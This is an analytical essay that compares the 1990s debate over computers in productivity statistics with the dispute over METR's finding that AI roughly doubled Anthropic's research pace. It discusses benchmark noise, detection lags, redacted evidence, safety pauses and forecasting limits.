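Both sides now blame mismeasurement. Some people say the figures hide AI's gains, as others once said of computers, because the public index omits the strongest internal models. Sceptics reply that lines of code and staff polls exaggerate what AI adds, and that an index of easily checked tasks exaggerates how much models have improved. By Baily and Gordon's test, the index could show a false acceleration only if its bias had grown, which could have happened if developers focused increasingly on the kinds of task it measures.

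A lag is plausible because the heavy use is recent. OpenAI's agents overtook its people in hours worked only in June 2026, and the models that benefited from their work may not have come out yet. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI was still mostly assisting them, but that there were signs it would soon do more on its own. A lag can be used to excuse any disappointing result, as it could for computers. But this one should be far shorter than the lag for electric motors, because Anthropic and OpenAI release new models every few months.

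Others blame missing complements, chiefly computing power and people's time for checking results. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power used for one type of experiment on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, and experiments on other models took up about 85% of what this freed. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips, so faster coding alone would have added little. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects rapid progress but argues that friction of this kind will keep self-improvement from running away. METR found no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

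The remaining possibility is that the true effect is small. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Rising costs don't settle the question, because spending and progress can both accelerate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from mathematics, where AI went within three years from failing at four-digit addition to results that astonished mathematicians. He thinks AI research also rewards persistence in collecting many easy gains. The analogy is weakest where research is expensive, since a machine can check a proof cheaply but often can't tell whether a new training method works until someone pays for a full-scale trial.

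## How long the dispute over AI research could last

Solow made his remark in July 1987 and withdrew it in March 2000. He told the *New York Times*, "You can now see computers in the productivity statistics," according to a reader's comment on Standup Economist. The twelve years and eight months in between are a poor guide to how long the dispute over AI could last, because productivity growth didn't accelerate until the end of 1995. For the first eight and a half years, Solow was right about the figures, and no method could have detected an acceleration. Economists' delay in recognizing the acceleration accounts for only the last four years.

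### Three intervals

| From | To | Length | Matching question about AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solow's remark, July 1987 | His concession, March 2000 | 12 years 8 months | How long can researchers use AI heavily before anyone sees faster progress? |
| Growth accelerates, end of 1995 | Most economists accept it, early 2000 | About 4 years | If progress has already sped up, how long until people agree that it has? |
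| Most economists accept it, early 2000 | Growth slows again, about 2004 | About 4 years | Once people agree, how long does the faster pace last? |

Solow's wait is the relevant one for anyone who doubts that AI has sped up research at all, but it is also the least reliable, because its length depends on the starting date. If the count starts with Anthropic's launch of Claude Code in February 2025, the wait for faster progress may have been only eight months, since METR compares the company's pace before and after October 2025.

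METR claims the change has already happened, so the better guide is the four years economists took to accept that productivity had accelerated. If Anthropic's pace did roughly double in October 2025, and AI researchers take as long to agree, they will agree around the start of 2030. Kahn and Rich thought economists were not close to agreement until the 2001 recession, which would move the date to late 2031.

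The 1990s dispute was also settled fairly quickly. After productivity growth slowed in 1973, the Council of Economic Advisers took until 1979 to cut its estimate of the trend to 1.5%. After growth slowed again around 2004, Fernald was still arguing in 2012 that the slowdown had started early, and the slowdown became hard to dispute only around 2015.

The productivity boom lasted about nine years, and economists spent nearly half of it arguing over whether it had begun. If a speed-up in AI research lasted only two years, a dispute as long as the one in the 1990s would outlast it. How long the speed-up lasts depends on bottlenecks such as computing power and data. thezvi regrets that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of various bottlenecks.

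### Faster measurements and a larger effect

AI researchers get new data far more often than economists do. An Epoch AI table lists seven models released in the nineteen weeks from 7 August to 17 December 2025 that score between 149.9 and 154.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical agency that reports quarterly publishes one or two figures in that time. The index also measures what models can do, whereas economists calculate total factor productivity only by subtraction.

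AI's effect on research may also be much larger than computers' effect on productivity. Annual growth in output per hour rose by about 1.2 percentage points in the 1990s, against quarterly noise of 2.5 points. METR thinks Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled.

Suppose the best score on an index normally rises by 15 points a year and single scores scatter around the trend by 2 points. The scatter is an assumption. A change of pace counts as visible once scores are 4 points above the old trend, which is twice the scatter. If the pace doubles, scores gain an extra 15 points a year, so the gap reaches 4 points after about 14 weeks. If the pace rises by only 10%, the extra gain is 1.5 points a year, and the gap takes about 2.7 years to reach 4 points.

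This assumes that an error in one score has no effect on the next. But progress may also vary with luck, since one good idea can improve every later model. Suppose instead that luck moves the trend by 4 points in a typical year and that lucky gains last. The total effect of luck then grows with the square root of time, and an extra gain of g points a year takes (8 ÷ g)² years to add up to twice the likely effect of luck.

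| Pace compared with normal | Extra points a year | Wait if only single scores scatter | Wait if progress varies with luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 15 | 14 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 1.9 times | 13.5 | 15 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 1.4 times | 6 | 8 months | 21 months |
| 1.2 times | 3 | 16 months | 7 years |
| 1.1 times | 1.5 | 2.7 years | 28 years |

A doubling of research speed should be obvious within months under either assumption, but a 10% speed-up might take a generation to confirm, and by then the answer would no longer matter.

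METR's own estimates span most of this table. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the headline figure of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis. Including the models of all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point.

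Epoch's table also gives a rough check on the assumed 2 points of scatter. GPT-5.2's interval runs from about 149 to 157 and GPT-5.1's from 148.8 to 152.0. If these are 95% intervals, the standard errors are about 2 points and 1 point, so the assumption is reasonable for recent models. It is much too small for older ones such as the original GPT-4, whose interval of 114.6 to 132.7 implies a standard error of nearly 5 points.

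A worse problem is that the best score rises in steps. OpenAI's o1 set a record of 142.3 in December 2024, and no model beat it for sixteen weeks. By 8 April 2025 the record was 4.6 points below a line rising from o1's score at 15 points a year, enough to count as a slowdown under the 4-point rule. Then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 came out within a week of each other. On 16 April the record was 146.8, only half a point below the line.

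A careful observer would therefore wait for several releases before announcing anything, which extends the fourteen weeks to about a year. METR published thirteen months after October 2025. That is much slower than in the illustration, but only about a quarter of the time economists needed.

### Private figures and changing yardsticks

Economists changed their minds in 2000 partly because anyone could redo the calculations. Gordon took the same official figures as Oliner and Sichel, subtracted a cyclical effect and got a different answer, and readers could see exactly why the results differed. Much of the evidence that METR used is not public, so outsiders cannot test other interpretations of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both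 organisations were unsure how to combine them.

Anthropic also chooses what it measures and how it describes the result. Its public risk report of August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just under twofold. The private version described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

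METR concluded that the public document on the whole understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, for a different reason, writing in its review that May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the report's staff survey was weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

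Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and fast progress appeals to investors, but its safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration as a threshold. An outsider can't tell from these incentives alone whether its figures are likely to be too high or too low.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also makes judgments about method, but it revises its old figures. Goto and colleagues list seven revisions of output per hour between 1971 and 2018 in which statisticians changed definitions or methods, typically altering several decades of figures. No agency does this for the share of research that Claude "leads" or for agent-workdays at OpenAI. Each company can change its definition, and nobody has to recalculate earlier years under the new one or publish the old series alongside the new series.

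ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised a company report on the same subject within weeks, but the report's estimate will not be independent. The unreleased models that raised METR's figure from 1.7 to 1.9 may provide a better check. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. If Anthropic releases them, anyone can test whether they are as good as its index implies.

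Independent tests have a limit of their own, because models eventually answer nearly every question. In the statistical model behind Epoch AI's mathematics index, the chance that an AI answers a typical question correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%, which means 23 more correct answers on a test of 100 such questions. When ability is already four units above difficulty, another unit raises the chance from 98.2% to 99.3%, which means only one more correct answer, so a large improvement cannot be distinguished from luck. Researchers then have to write harder tests and link them to the old ones, and the size of the measured improvement depends partly on how they do it. Statisticians faced much the same problem when they compared a new computer with one that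 was no longer on sale.

The possible causes of faster progress are also hard to separate because they grow at the same time. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies also use computing power for experiments and for running agents. If a company triples its experiments and its use of agents in the same year, and progress speeds up by 10 points, that year's data fit equally well whether the agents contributed all 10 points, 5 or none. Separating the two effects would require a period, or another company, in which one grew without the other.

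Safety pauses don't cleanly provide such periods, because they change several things at once. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. If AI makes a company's research 1.3 times as fast but the company stops training for 8 weeks of the year, it makes 1.3 × 44/52, or 1.1, times its normal progress. A 30% speed-up then looks like 10%. When the pause ends, the delayed models may arrive close together and look like a new acceleration. Filardo had to allow for the same effect in 1995, when productivity was catching up after a recession.

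### A test on the acceleration of 2024

Most of these problems make it hard to tell what caused a change of pace, but they matter less for telling whether one occurred. Researchers will therefore probably agree that AI progress sped up well before they agree on how much of the speedup AI caused. One earlier acceleration allows a test of this prediction.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterward. Its data ran to December 2025, about twenty months after the change. Under the illustration's rule, an extra 7 points a year should have stood out after about seven months. But the rule assumes a scatter of 2 points, and the older scores were less accurate than that. The interval for the original GPT-4 suggests a scatter of 5 points, which would lengthen the wait to about seventeen months, close to the actual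 twenty.

It is clearer that the pace rose than by how much. The earlier pace depends on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI warned are very uncertain. The record rose from 109.0 in December 2021 to 127.2 in April 2024, or 7.9 points a year. Measured from GPT-3.5's score of 118.6 in March 2022, the earlier pace was only about 4 points a year. Moving the starting point by three months changes the estimated acceleration from a little less than double to more than triple.

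The date of the speed-up also depends on the measure. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task models can complete sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months later than growth in Epoch's index. The two measures are not independent, since both depend heavily on programming and other tasks that companies train their models to do.

The cause remained unresolved for longer. In April 2026, two years after the break, Epoch tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for models that reason step by step before answering and one for models that don't, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But within a few months of one another, companies had begun using more computing power to run each model and relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, and models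 had begun to write out their reasoning. Epoch could not separate the effects of these changes.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggested that companies had not trained their models for this kind of test, or that there was too little data from before the change to detect an acceleration.

This fits the idea that detection comes first, but the effect of AI on research is harder to detect than the effect of reasoning models. Analysts knew when reasoning models had appeared and which models they were, so they could sort the data into two groups. Researchers' use of AI grew month by month, and every new model since 2025 has benefited from it to some degree.

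METR guesses that most of the acceleration as of October 2026 is due to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If so, the break in the scores and the effect of AI came at different times, and a break in October 2025 is not in itself evidence of AI's effect.

People with good access to the data also disagree. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought the pace had about doubled, which implies that some did not. Thomas Kwa, who has worked on these estimates at METR, tried to use the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic to calculate how much more productive researchers had become. He warned that the assumptions and the conclusion were his own and that others at METR disagreed.

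The disagreement over code is a real disagreement about how research works. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of code, and coding used to take half of researchers' time, then by Amdahl's law even instant coding would let them run only twice as many experiments. That would take only twice as much code, but Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much as they used to. Either they can replace other kinds of work with code, in which case AI has helped a great deal, or much of the extra code is of little use.

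### Are laboratories anything like a country?

One could object that a national economy is a poor model for a few laboratories. A country has millions of firms, and most were slow to buy computers and slower to reorganise around them. The companies that build AI adopted it almost at once. The factories David described had to wear out before their owners rebuilt them, which took longer than any change at Anthropic does.

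*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) gives a reason to expect the two disputes to end at different times. Moll and Imas believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they think annual growth in advanced economies is extremely unlikely to exceed 10% in the next 10 to 15 years. Slower growth could still be substantial, since 4.7% a year would double output in fifteen years. Automating AI research is only one of five conditions they think explosive growth requires. Others include fast automation across the whole economy and continued spending on whatever is automated rather than on things that still need people. AI research could therefore become much faster while productivity figures hardly move.

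They also suspect that people inside the AI industry extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to everyone else. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of extrapolating from the whole economy to one company. Slow growth in output per hour across the economy is very weak evidence that AI isn't speeding up research at Anthropic.

Laboratories can also run randomized trials. Nobody could have taken computers away from a random half of American firms in 1988, but a company could toss a coin for each research task to decide whether staff may use AI. Suppose that the logarithm of the time a task takes has a standard deviation of 1, so that tasks often differ in length by a factor of three or more. If AI makes the work s times as fast, the gain reaches twice its standard error after about 8 ÷ (ln s)² tasks in each group. That is 36 tasks with AI and 36 without for Greenblatt's estimate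 of 1.6, and about 880 of each for a gain of 10%.

A trial could settle within months whether AI makes researchers several times as fast at a given kind of task. Working out how much AI speeds up the whole company is harder, because a trial of individual tasks would not show whether people spent the saved time well, whether they had to wait for chips, or whether AI had changed which projects they chose. Still, a trial would replace the guesses staff make in surveys, so a company could end this part of the dispute if it wanted to.

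The objection is right about delay, because the decades factories took to benefit are not a good reason to expect the same of AI research. It is less persuasive about whether gains can be attributed to the technology. Brynjolfsson and Hitt had data on about 600 firms and still could not rule out that better-run firms both bought more computers and grew faster. METR examined one company, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Even if every leading developer allowed such a review, there would be only a handful to compare.

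### Predicting from past curves

Historians and political theorists object more generally to forecasts of this kind. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) collects some that failed. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal output, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the early 2000s Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet and predicted that use would settle at around 72%. It is about 92% in the United States and still rising.

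Modis had an easier problem than anyone forecasting AI research, because the share of people online cannot exceed 100%. Nobody knows the ceiling for AI capabilities, or whether there is one. Fisher and Severini object that fitting such a curve to history assumes the pattern the curve is supposed to explain. The intervals taken from the computer dispute are open to a similar objection, because they are useful only if learning about AI research resembles learning about productivity, and the computer dispute can't establish that. The computer dispute also became famous because the boom eventually arrived, so it has the same selection problem as the dynamo.

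Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about the future of AI mainly because they hold different beliefs about how technology develops, so technical evidence cannot settle the disagreement. That seems too strong for the narrow question of whether Anthropic's pace has doubled, which more data can answer, but more plausible for the question of what happens next. Modis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil looked at much the same trends for years, and by Kurzweil's account they differed only over how soon the curves would level off. Two people who accept METR's figure of 1.9 could disagree in the same way about 2028.
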